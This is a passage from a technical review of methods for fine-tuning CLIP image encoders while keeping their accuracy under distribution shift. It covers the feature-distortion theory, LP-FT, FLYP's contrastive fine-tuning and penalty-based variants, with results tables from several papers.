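If a direction $u$ is at right angles to every training input, then $Xu = 0$. The gradient multiplied by $u is also zero, so training never changes $Bu$, the features of an input along $u$. Training does change the features along the training directions. The same head has to work with both, but training fits it only to the features that changed.

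The gradient also contains the model's current errors, $XB^{\top}v - Y$. If the head fits the training data from the start, these errors are close to zero and the encoder hardly changes.

### A worked example

Let the inputs have two entries and the encoder produce one feature, with $B = (1, 1)$ and a true head of 1. The correct output is then the sum of the two entries. Suppose all training inputs lie along $(1, 0)$, so that training changes only the first entry of $B$, written $b$. For the input $(1, 0)$ the model outputs $vb$, and the correct answer is 1. With infinitely small training steps, known as gradient flow, the two numbers change at the rates

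$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2(vb-1)\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -2(vb-1)\,v$$

Multiplying the left equation by $v$ and the right one by $b$ gives the same result, so $v^2$ and $b^2$ grow at the same rate and $v^2 - b^2$ stays constant. When the head starts at 0.5, this constant is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$. Training ends when $vb = 1$, and the only positive solution is $v \approx 0.83$ and $b \approx 1.20$.

| Starting head | Final v | Final b | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
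|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1 (fitted first) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct output is 1 in both of the last two columns. Every model fits the training data perfectly, so they all give the same outputs on inputs along $(1, 0)$. Only the model whose head started at the right value is also correct in the unseen direction. Fitting the head with $B$ frozen finds that value, because $v = 1$ is then the only solution. The error is already zero when full training begins, so full training changes nothing.

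### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues extended this argument to any number of features, in the following setting:

- The network is linear, with squared error and gradient flow.
- The correct output is $v_\star^{\top}B_\star x$ for all inputs, and the pretrained encoder $B_0$ is within a distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$, up to a rotation. Both matrices have perpendicular rows of length 1.
- The training inputs span fewer than $d-k$ dimensions, which leaves many directions unseen.
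- The shifted inputs vary in every direction. Formally, the matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$ is invertible.

At every moment $t$ of fine-tuning, the error under shift then satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shift}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\!\big(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert\big)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

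Here $w_\star = B_\star^{\top}v_\star$, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest singular value of $\Sigma$. The angle $\theta$ is the largest angle between the directions that the pretrained features respond to and the directions missing from the training data, and $\cos\theta$ must be positive. The quantity $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^{\top}v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^{\top}v_\star)^2|$ measures how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the correct head $v_\star$.

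We can apply the bound to the worked example by dividing $B$ by $\sqrt{2}$ to give it length 1, multiplying the starting and true heads by $\sqrt{2}$, and setting $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix. The right-hand side is then 0.21. After fine-tuning, this rescaled model outputs 0.71 for $(0, 1)$, an error of 0.29, so the bound is fairly tight here.

Because the bound holds throughout training, stopping early cannot remove the error. The bound disappears if the head starts at the right value, since $\varphi$ is then zero. It also weakens as the pretrained features get worse, because the proof has to allow for the possibility that errors from pretraining and fine-tuning could in principle cancel.

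Kumar and colleagues also proved that, as the features approach perfection, a linear probe's error under shift becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. With imperfect features, fine-tuning fits the reference data better. They proved that fitting the head first avoids the damage, but only for perfect features, where the full training that follows changes nothing. They could not prove an upper limit on the error for imperfect features, which is the case that matters in practice.

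### Linear probing, then fine-tuning

The resulting method, LP-FT, has three steps:

1. **Fit the head.** Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its features.
2. **Copy the fitted classifier** into the network's final layer.
3. **Fine-tune all the weights**, usually at a lower learning rate than ordinary fine-tuning would use.

The learning rate and stopping point are chosen using held-out images from the target task. Linear probing takes little compute, so the whole procedure takes about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Some practitioners already trained networks in this order, but Kumar and colleagues were the first to do so to preserve accuracy under distribution shift.

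Across ten natural shifts, average accuracy was 59.3% for fine-tuning from a random head, 66.2% for linear probing and 68.9% for linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT). On the reference data, the three methods scored 85.1%, 82.9% and 85.7%. Only some of these experiments used CLIP. The others used versions of MoCo, which pretrains an encoder on images without labels or captions. The table also includes two CLIP experiments on Living-17, where a model learns animal groups such as "bear" from some species and is tested on others.

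| Training data and shifted test | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP encoders** | | | |
| ImageNet, average of four shifts (ViT-B/16) | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| DomainNet sketches to other styles (ResNet-50) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Living-17, new species (ViT-B/16) | 81.5% | 87.6% | 86.1% |
| Living-17, new species (ResNet-50) | 67.3% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| **MoCo encoders (ResNet-50)** | | | |
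| Living-17, new species | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of 30 broad categories | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, another small-image dataset | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |

(The ImageNet figure for LP-FT follows from its ten-shift average and its scores on the other six.)

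LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning in every row, but with CLIP its advantage over a plain linear probe was small or negative. Ordinary fine-tuning beat linear probing only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble their training sets, and when the starting features were worse. With an older MoCo encoder, fine-tuning scored 71% on the new species in Living-17 and linear probing scored 66%. Both exceptions fit the theory, which assumes good features and a large shift. None of these test sets contains synthetic corruptions, on which Trivedi and colleagues later tested LP-FT.

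Early stopping did not bring ordinary fine-tuning up to the accuracy of linear probing, which is consistent with the theorem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%. On Living-17 with MoCo, they also tried other ways to protect the features. Accuracy under shift was 80.4% with a learning rate ten times as high for the head, 80.0% with a penalty on distance from the original weights, and 81.0% with a frozen encoder and a second, trainable network beside it. All three improved on fine-tuning but stayed below LP-FT's 82.6%.

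The large gaps for CLIP may have causes other than the head. On DomainNet, fine-tuning scored only 84.5% even on sketches, the style it trained on, while the linear probe scored 89.4%. Distortion in unseen directions does not explain this loss on familiar images, and Kumar and colleagues suspect the small training set of about 20,000 images. On ImageNet, they tried learning rates from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ for ordinary fine-tuning but from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the second stage of LP-FT. They did not find the comparison very sensitive to this choice, but Wortsman and colleagues found that a high learning rate alone can lower CLIP's accuracy under shift by eight points. The fine-tuned model's 52.4% on ImageNet-R was also unusually low. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, ordinary fine-tuning of the same encoder gave 65.6%, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

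### Do the features move as predicted?

If the theory is right, fine-tuning should change the features of training-like images more than those of shifted images. Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's features moved. On Living-17 with MoCo, fine-tuning moved them an average of 0.0188 for familiar species and 0.0167 for new ones. With LP-FT, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009, about one seventeenth as large. Across five datasets and both training methods, the features of training-like images moved further in nine of ten comparisons.

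The features of the new species moved less than those of the familiar ones, as the theory predicts, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. They moved 89% as far, whereas features in unseen directions do not move at all in the linear model. Photographs of a brown bear and a black bear have much in common, so training on one also changes how the encoder represents the other.

In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) repeated the measurement on three CLIP vision transformers, and the prediction failed. Fine-tuning on ImageNet moved features about equally far for reference and shifted images, while fine-tuning on DomainNet's photographs moved them further for the other styles than for photographs. Nam and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the theory's assumptions that the network is linear and that shifted images lie at right angles to the training data.

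Average distance is a crude test because it ignores direction. The features of a photograph and a sketch might move equally far, but the photograph's towards the correct class and the sketch's away from it. The result therefore rules out the simple prediction about distance, but fine-tuning could still make features suit the head on some images and not on others.

### CLIP already has a good head

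CLIP's text encoder can supply the starting classifier head, so the head does not need to be random. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggested starting from the text-derived head, and WiSE-FT does so, yet robustness still falls during fine-tuning. Nam and colleagues compared three starting heads at the same learning rate. The table gives average accuracy over four ImageNet shifts or, for models trained on DomainNet photographs, over four other DomainNet styles.

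| Encoder and training data | No fine-tuning | Head of zeros | Probed head (LP-FT) | Zero-shot head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 49.6% | 45.6% | 44.9% | 47.4% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 59.3% | 55.6% | 53.3% | 57.1% |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 71.8% | 68.2% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| ViT-B/32, DomainNet | 52.4% | 47.3% | 41.4% | 49.8% |
| ViT-B/16, DomainNet | 58.3% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 54.7% |
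| ViT-L/14, DomainNet | 66.3% | 62.5% | 54.8% | 63.6% |

The zero-shot head was the best starting point every time, which supports the claim that the head matters. But it improved on a head of zeros by only 0.4 to 2.5 points and still left a loss of 2.2 to 3.6 points. An uninformative head can therefore explain only part of the damage. It also cannot explain the 48.1% that Kumar and colleagues reported for fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, since a head of zeros reached 55.6% on the same four shifts at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

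LP-FT did worst in every row, even though Nam and colleagues confirmed that it changed the features less. The likely reason is the probed head. With ViT-B/16 and DomainNet, the linear probe scored 47.5% under shift before any fine-tuning of the encoder, 10.8 points below the zero-shot classifier. The theorem doesn't account for this loss, because it assumes that one head is right for all inputs and that probing finds it when the features are good. A head fitted to photographs may work poorly on sketches even with good features.

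*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite with the same ViT-B/16. Fine-tuning on ImageNet from the zero-shot head lowered average accuracy over five shifts from 58.7% to 54.8%, while LP-FT raised it to 60.5%. LP-FT also scored slightly higher on ImageNet, at 81.8% against 81.4%.

Differences in tuning may explain the conflict. Goyal and colleagues tuned the training settings for each method, whereas Nam and colleagues compared the heads at a single learning rate. A probed head already fits most of the training images, so LP-FT can use a low learning rate without losing accuracy on the task. A comparison at a fixed rate removes that advantage. The probes also differed, scoring 79.9% on ImageNet for Goyal and colleagues and 78.6% for Nam and colleagues. Running all three heads from the same probe over the same range of learning rates would help separate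 these explanations.

### When linear probing is the least robust choice

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* seems to contradict the whole account. Of the seven strategies it tested, linear probing was the least accurate under distribution shift (61%, against 73% for full fine-tuning). The other five had results broadly similar to those of full fine-tuning.

The encoder was a vision transformer pretrained on the labelled images of ImageNet-21k, which are mostly photographs. It was trained on one DomainNet style, such as clip art or quick drawings, and tested on the others. Kumar and colleagues had chosen CLIP for DomainNet because CLIP's pretraining included both photographs and sketches. They expected an encoder pretrained only on ImageNet to have weaker features for these styles, in which case linear probing might do worse than fine-tuning. Accuracy on the other styles was higher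 after training on infographics (73%) or quick drawings (72%) than on photographs (64%), perhaps because the encoder had more to learn from unfamiliar styles.

So the result is evidence against linear probing as a general recipe, but not against the theorem, which assumes good features. It also provides little evidence about LP-FT, which was not among the seven strategies and lets the encoder adapt after the head is trained.

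The same reversal occurs with CLIP on tasks it is poorly suited to. Goyal and colleagues found that linear probing scored 31.1 on new iWildCam cameras, compared with 35.0 for fine-tuning and 34.7 for LP-FT. On satellite images from the worst-scoring region, linear probing scored 30.5%, fine-tuning 39.2% and LP-FT 40.4%. Zero-shot CLIP scored only 11.0 and 18.7% on these tests, so the encoder needed to change, and the choice of starting head made little difference.

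### Later theory: errors, head size and the first layer

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, dropped the assumption that the pretrained features are nearly ideal. They wrote the change in image $j$'s features $z^{(j)}$ after one training step as approximately

$$z_{t+1}^{(j)} - z_t^{(j)} \approx \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa^{(j,n)}\,\big(\nabla_z q^{(n)}\big)^{\top}\big(e_{y_n} - p^{(n)}\big)$$

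where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $N$ the number of training images. The factor $\kappa^{(j,n)}$ measures how strongly a change made for training image $n$ carries over to image $j$. In a linear encoder it depends on the dot product of the two inputs, which is zero for inputs at right angles, as in the original theorem. In a deep network it need not be zero, which would allow the features of shifted images to move as much as Nam and colleagues observed. The middle factor describes how the head's scores $q$ respond to the features.

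The last factor is the gap between the correct label $e_{y_n}$ and the predicted probabilities $p^{(n)}$, which Ren and colleagues call energy. With two classes, a head that splits its probability evenly has an energy of 0.71, and one that gives the correct class 90% has an energy of 0.14. Under some simplifying assumptions, the average distance that features move is at most a constant times the average energy at the start. This also suggests why a zero-shot head offers only partial protection, since zero-shot ViT-B/16 misclassifies about a third of ImageNet and so still starts with a lot of energy.

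However, features that only roughly suit the new task need to change more, and a fully trained head leaves too little training signal to improve them. Ren and colleagues found that a network pretrained on ImageNet did best on STL when they stopped training the head before it converged. But they chose how long to train the head by validation accuracy on the target task, which can miss a loss of accuracy under shift.

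Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, attributed the benefit of training the head first to the size of the head's weights as well as its accuracy. For given errors, doubling the head's weights doubles how far each step moves the features but quadruples the resulting change in the model's scores. A head with doubled weights therefore needs only half as much feature movement to produce the same change in scores. Linear probing enlarges the head more than ordinary fine-tuning does, because the head has to fit the labels without any change to the encoder. Larger weights can make the model's stated confidence less reliable, but dividing the scores by a suitable constant corrects this. The paper's experiments used language models, so the effect on CLIP is still a prediction.

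Changing the first layer too much can also reduce robustness. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) gave every model a random head and compared two training algorithms. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for all weights, while AdamW takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients are consistently large. Across five datasets, CLIP's ViT-B/16 averaged 67.9% accuracy under distribution shift with SGD and 8.1 points more with AdamW. The gradients were far larger in the first layer, which converts image patches into vectors, than elsewhere, so SGD changed that layer too much. Freezing it, which affects less than 1% of the model's weights, raised SGD's accuracy under shift by 8.0 points, even though the head still started from random weights.

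### Head-first training and weight averaging

LP-FT and weight averaging recover much of the same accuracy. Goyal and colleagues averaged the weights of each fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with those of the original, choosing $\alpha$ by accuracy on ImageNet validation images. This raised average accuracy over the five shifts from 54.8% to 61.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 60.5% to 61.8% for LP-FT. Averaging shrank the advantage of fitting the head first from 5.7 points to 0.5.

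LP-FT may also reduce the benefit of combining several fine-tuned models by making them more similar. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that copies of the language model BERT became more alike when trained with LP-FT, probably because fitting a linear head leads every run to nearly the same starting point. This may also keep some runs away from poor solutions.

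## The case for keeping the contrastive loss

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the text encoder at most once, to initialize the classification head, and then trains the image encoder without it. On one view, the model becomes less robust because nothing keeps its image features aligned with the text, so it loses what it learned from captions about styles and settings. The most direct remedy is to fine-tune with the contrastive loss used in pretraining.

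### How FLYP works

Goyal and colleagues call this method FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain". Each training step has three parts:

1. **Turn labels into captions.** For each labelled image in the batch, pick a template at random and insert the class name, as in "a photo of a small crane".
2. **Apply the contrastive loss.** Each image has to pick out its own caption from all those in the batch, and each caption its own image.
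3. **Update both encoders.**

The fine-tuned encoders then classify new images the same way zero-shot CLIP does. They have no separate classification head, so they can still accept class names that were not in the fine-tuning data.

### A batch with repeated labels

Web captions are nearly all different, but captions made from class labels repeat. In a random batch of 512 ImageNet images, about 40% share their class with at least one other image. The contrastive loss treats the other image's caption as a wrong match, even if the two captions are identical.

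An example batch contains images of two dogs and a cat, all captioned with the template "a photo of a". The table gives made-up values, up to a common factor, for $e^{u\cdot v/\tau}$, the exponentiated similarity between each image and caption.

| | Dog A's caption | Dog B's caption | Cat's caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Dog B | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 8 |

When dog A chooses among the captions, it gives its own 6/15, or 40%, the identical one another 40%, and the cat's 20%. Even a perfect model could not give the right caption more than 50%. This ceiling does no harm. If $P$ is the total probability on the two dog captions, the loss is

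$$-\ln\frac{P}{2} = -\ln P + \ln 2$$

and the constant $\ln 2$ has no effect on the gradient. In this direction, FLYP therefore trains like cross-entropy over the classes in the batch, except that a class with two images counts twice in the comparison.

In the caption-to-image direction, by contrast, the dog caption assigns 60% probability to dog A, 30% to dog B and 10% to the cat. One copy of the caption has dog A as its correct answer and the other has dog B, so their combined loss is lowest when each dog gets 50%. The gradient with respect to dog A's scaled similarity is $2\times0.6-1=+0.2$, which pushes dog A away from a correct description. For dog B it is $2\times0.3-1=-0.4$, which pulls dog B closer. The image-to-caption direction adds $-0.2$ for each dog, so the total is $0$ for dog A and $-0.6$ for dog B. Repeated labels thus even out how closely images of the same class match their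 description.

When a batch contains two dog images whose captions come from different templates, the caption vectors differ, and the contrastive loss also tries to separate each image from the other's caption. This seems wasteful, so Goyal and colleagues tried leaving such same-class pairs out of the loss. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on PatchCamelyon, a tumour-detection task with only two classes, where about half of each batch shares any given label. Perhaps evening out the similarities between images and captions of the same class is useful in itself, but the experiment does not show this.

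### Results with and without averaging

The table compares FLYP with ordinary fine-tuning from the zero-shot head and with LP-FT, all on ViT-B/16. The averaged models use the mixing coefficient with the best validation score on the fine-tuning task.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% | 48.1 | 35.0 |
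| LP-FT | 81.8% | 60.5% | 49.7 | 34.7 |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.2% | 52.2 | 35.6 |
| **Averaged with the original** | | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.5% | 61.3% | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| LP-FT | 82.1% | 61.8% | 50.2 | 35.7 |
| FLYP | 82.9% | 63.2% | 52.5 | 37.1 |

Before averaging, FLYP was more accurate than LP-FT on ImageNet, but it was more accurate under shift only after averaging. On new iWildCam cameras, FLYP's small advantage before averaging may be due to chance, since its score has a margin of error of 1.2. On satellite images from the worst-scoring region, FLYP scored 41.3% and LP-FT 40.4%, and the margins of error again overlap.

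FLYP did especially well with few labels. With 32 labelled examples per class, it scored 76.4% on PatchCamelyon, compared with 75.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.9% for LP-FT. On Rendered SST2, where the model classifies a sentence shown in an image as positive or negative, FLYP scored 68.0%, compared with 63.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 63.6% for LP-FT. These tests measure accuracy on familiar data. The relevant result for robustness is few-shot ImageNet, where averaged FLYP beat averaged LP-FT under distribution shift by 1.5 points with four images per class and by 0.8 points with 16.

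Later comparisons found a smaller benefit for ViT-B/16. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reported averages over the five shifts of 57.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, 59.4% for FLYP and 59.9% for LP-FT. FLYP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning was 1.9 points instead of 5.4, mostly because the ordinary model did better. With the larger ViT-L/14, FLYP led ordinary fine-tuning by 5.5 points (71.4% against 66.0%), and LP-FT scored only 64.1%. With a ResNet-50, FLYP led by less than a point.

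### Separating the loss from the text encoder

FLYP differs from ordinary fine-tuning in several ways at once. Goyal and colleagues changed them one at a time:

- **Cross-entropy with a text-based head.** They used the class descriptions' vectors as the head and trained both encoders with cross-entropy. On iWildCam, the score fell by 2 points on familiar cameras and 0.6 on new ones. On ImageNet, this version did much worse than FLYP.
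- **Contrastive loss with a frozen text encoder.** This cost 2.5 points on familiar iWildCam cameras and 1.3 on new ones. It also did worse on ImageNet.
- **One template instead of 80.** This made no difference to the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.
- **Both losses together.** Adding cross-entropy to the contrastive loss made the averaged models worse.

The contrastive loss therefore contributes to the benefit, along with the text-based head and the trainable text encoder. It works best when both encoders can adapt to each other.

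### Penalties that tie images to text

Other researchers kept cross-entropy and added a penalty to preserve the link with text. In *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) began by measuring how fine-tuning affects a model's recognition of context, such as style, background and viewpoint. They tested how well CLIP could classify images as photos, cartoons, sketches or art paintings. The original model was right 82.5% of the time and the fine-tuned one 26.7%, barely better than chance.

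This test pairs the fine-tuned image encoder with CLIP's original text encoder. The low score could mean that the features have lost information about style, or that they still contain it in a form that no longer matches the original text vectors. Training a linear probe to recognise style from the fine-tuned features would help distinguish these explanations.

Their method, CAR-FT, averages the text vectors for each template over all classes, so that one vector stands for "a sketch of" and another for "a dark photo of". These vectors form a matrix $W_{\text{context}}$, which gives a probability for each context:

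$$p_\theta(x) = \text{softmax}\big(g_\theta(x)^{\top}W_{\text{context}}\big)$$

The training loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty for departing from the original model's context probabilities:

$$\ell\big(f(x,\theta),y\big) + \alpha_{\text{KL}}\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

$\alpha_{\text{KL}}$ sets the strength of the penalty and is 1 by default. After CAR-FT, the model recognised contexts with 83.5% accuracy. With ViT-B/16, CAR-FT scored 83.3% on ImageNet and averaged 56.9% over the five shifts, compared with 81.2% and 48.7% for ordinary fine-tuning from the zero-shot head. (All of Mao and colleagues' averages are low because their models scored only about 30% on ObjectNet, where other studies report over 50%.) Averaging the CAR-FT model with the original raised accuracy under shift by another two points but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 points. For encoders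 with weak pretraining, CAR-FT gained at most 0.3 points, presumably because the original model's context predictions were poor.

Nam and colleagues argue that fine-tuning weakens CLIP's connection to text of every kind, not only to descriptions of context. To measure this, they generated 10,000 strings of random words and word fragments and checked how much fine-tuning changed each image's similarity to them. They call the average squared change the energy gap. Across several fine-tuning methods, models with a smaller gap retained more of their accuracy under distribution shift.

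Their method, Lipsum-FT, adds this gap to the cross-entropy loss, using $M$ new random texts $t_m$ at each step:

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(h(t_m)\cdot g_\theta(x) - h(t_m)\cdot g_{\theta_0}(x)\Big)^2$$

With ViT-B/16, Lipsum-FT scored 83.3% on ImageNet and averaged 62.7% over four distribution shifts, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 82.8% and 57.1%. On DomainNet, Lipsum-FT averaged 59.1% over the unfamiliar styles, compared with 54.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 58.3% for the zero-shot model.

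Nam and colleagues also tested the two changes that turn CAR-FT into Lipsum-FT, separately and together. On DomainNet's infographics, CAR-FT scored 43.3%. Replacing its KL penalty with a squared difference raised this to 44.5%, replacing its context descriptions with random texts raised it to 45.8%, and doing both raised it to 46.0%. Covering many directions of the text space therefore seems to matter more than choosing meaningful descriptions.

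Lipsum-FT may not be better than CAR-FT in general. CAR-FT averaged only 59.4% over the four ImageNet shifts in Nam and colleagues' experiments, but it averaged 63.0% in Mao and colleagues' own experiments with the same encoder and test sets, about the same as Lipsum-FT.

### Additions to the contrastive loss

CaRot, the method of Oh, Lim and colleagues, keeps FLYP's loss and adds two terms:

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda_1\lVert W^{\top}W - I\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{distil}}$$

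The middle term keeps the columns of $W$, the image encoder's last matrix, close to perpendicular, so that the features overlap less. The last term is self-distillation. A slow-moving average of the model's own weights acts as a teacher, and the model is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every image and caption in the batch. These probabilities are softer than the labels, which discourages overconfidence.

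CaRot's extra terms come from an upper bound on error under shift, which falls as the model's confidence becomes more accurate on familiar data and its features become less redundant. The bound is too loose to predict accuracy, since the redundancy term alone usually exceeds the largest possible error. CaRot still performed well, scoring 83.1% on ImageNet and 62.6% over the five shifts, the latter 3.2 points above FLYP. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy under shift was 7.9 points, compared with 18.4 for FLYP and 7.4 for the zero-shot model.

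An ablation shows how much each loss contributed to average accuracy over the five shifts:

| | Without self-distillation | With self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Contrastive loss | 59.4% | 62.3% |

Switching to the contrastive loss added less than two points, while self-distillation added about three. Cross-entropy with self-distillation beat the contrastive loss without self-distillation. The perpendicularity term added the remaining 0.3 points.

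*StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) also builds on FLYP, but tries to stop the model from learning misleading cues such as backgrounds. The paper found that the contrastive loss alone does not prevent this. It tested models on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 25.9% for zero-shot CLIP, 21.5% after FLYP on ImageNet and 27.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

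StarFT asks a language model for cues that might mislead a classifier and adds them to the captions, as in "a photo of a husky in the mountains". For each image, it compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities over these altered captions, $q_i$, with the original model's, $\tilde q_i$:

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{KL}(\tilde q_i\,\Vert\,q_i)$$

The comparison leaves out captions of the image's true class, so the penalty does not limit learning when the original model is bad at the task. Accuracy on the hardest Waterbirds group rose to 40.2%. StarFT scored 82.9% on ImageNet and averaged 64.4% over four distribution shifts, while FLYP scored 82.6% and averaged 60.6%.

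The misleading phrases themselves explain little of the ImageNet result. In a simpler version of the method, accuracy under shift was 63.8% with random words added to the captions and 64.2% with misleading phrases. Most of the gain over FLYP came from matching the original model at all, as with Lipsum-FT. Phrases about image quality, such as "blurred" and "overexposed", worked as well as those about backgrounds, but the test sets covered the usual natural shifts, so these results don't measure accuracy on blurred images.

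A newer method returns to the problem of repeated labels. Oh, Kang and Ryu (2026), in *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models*, argue that treating images of the same class as unrelated makes learning harder. They count every caption of the right class as correct and add a term that rewards high similarity to correct captions relative to wrong ones. For image $i$, with correct captions $P(i)$, wrong captions $N(i)$ and scaled similarities $s_{ik}$, the loss is

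$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{k\in P(i)}\log p_{ik} \;-\; \log\frac{\sum_{k\in P(i)}e^{s_{ik}}}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that image $i$ gives to caption $k$. In the batch of two dogs and a cat, the left-hand term, summed over both directions, equals FLYP's loss exactly, because the two dog captions are identical. Counting both as correct changes something only if the captions differ. Here they do, since the method also randomly alters the training images and names the alteration in the caption. For dog A, the fraction on the right is 12/3 = 4.

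On ViT-B/16, contrastive fine-tuning had the best combination of ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift of the methods compared. It also kept improving with longer training, while several other methods got worse.

### Similar robustness without text

Morelli and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods that use only images did no worse than methods that keep text in the training loss, which is evidence against the idea that robustness depends on the text. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with cross-entropy and a simple penalty on the squared distance between the new and original image features, $\lambda\lVert g_\theta(x)-g_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$. Their main method, SAE-FT, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the features down into recognisable concepts. It penalises the model for using concepts that the original model did not detect in the image.

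| Method | Text in the training loss | ImageNet | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| FLYP | Yes | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| CAR-FT | Yes | 81.9% | 62.5% |
| CaRot | Yes | 83.1% | 63.7% |
| StarFT | Yes | 82.9% | 64.4% |
| Distance penalty on features | No | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | No | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The plain penalty matched StarFT under shift and beat FLYP by almost four points. Both image-only methods also beat FLYP on satellite images from the worst-scoring region, at 42.8% against 40.1%. CaRot scored only 26.8% there, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its teacher starting as a zero-shot model that is weak on satellite images.

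These results are consistent with the link to text being important, because if an image's features stay where they were, so do their similarities to every text vector from the original text encoder. Lipsum-FT's penalty also limits feature movement. With $\Delta = g_\theta(x)-g_{\theta_0}(x)$, it equals the average of $\tfrac12(h(t_m)\cdot\Delta)^2$, so it is stronger in directions where the random text vectors are large. If those vectors pointed equally in all directions, it would match a direct penalty on feature movement up to a constant.

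Tests on other tasks suggest that SAE-FT preserved the link between images and class names better than FLYP. When models fine-tuned on ImageNet classified four other datasets from their class names alone, SAE-FT averaged 87.8%, FLYP 85.0% and ordinary fine-tuning 83.1%, compared with 86.7% for the original CLIP. The result for ordinary fine-tuning is also evidence against the strongest version of the argument, since cross-entropy training weakens the link but does not destroy it, even though recognition of context fell almost to chance in Mao and colleagues' test.

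### Shape and texture

The choice of loss also affects which cues a model relies on. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) used images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Shape bias is the share of correct answers that follow the shape rather than the texture.

| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.575 | 0.473 |
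| Cross-entropy fine-tuning on ImageNet | 0.401 | 0.345 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning on ImageNet | 0.561 | 0.448 |

Both methods used the same training images, so ImageNet cannot explain the drop in shape bias after cross-entropy training. Tu and colleagues suggest that the alignment between images and text helps the encoder use shape. Contrastive fine-tuning may instead preserve shape bias because it changes the encoder less. CoOp and Tip-Adapter, which leave the encoder frozen, also kept shape bias near its original level.

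In each of seven pairs of fine-tuned models, the model trained on larger images had the lower shape bias. For a ViT-B/16 pretrained on OpenAI's data, shape bias fell from 0.41 at 224 pixels to 0.35 at 384 pixels, while ImageNet accuracy rose from 86% to 87%. Accuracy on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the images' textures, fell from 23% to 22%. A fair comparison of losses therefore has to use the same resolution.

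Relying on texture might make a model more vulnerable to blur and noise. Blur removes fine detail, which carries much of an object's texture, and noise adds fine detail of its own, while large outlines often survive both. If texture reliance does have this effect, cross-entropy fine-tuning should hurt performance on blurred or noisy images more than contrastive fine-tuning does. This is an inference from how the corruptions work, and the shape-bias tests do not measure it. It also would not apply to corruptions that change an object's outline, such as elastic distortion.

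### Why FLYP works is still unclear

Goyal and colleagues suspect that FLYP works because its loss exactly matches the pretraining loss, but they call the reason an open question. Although the formula is the same, FLYP's captions come from templates, and its batches of 512 are far smaller than those used to pretrain CLIP.

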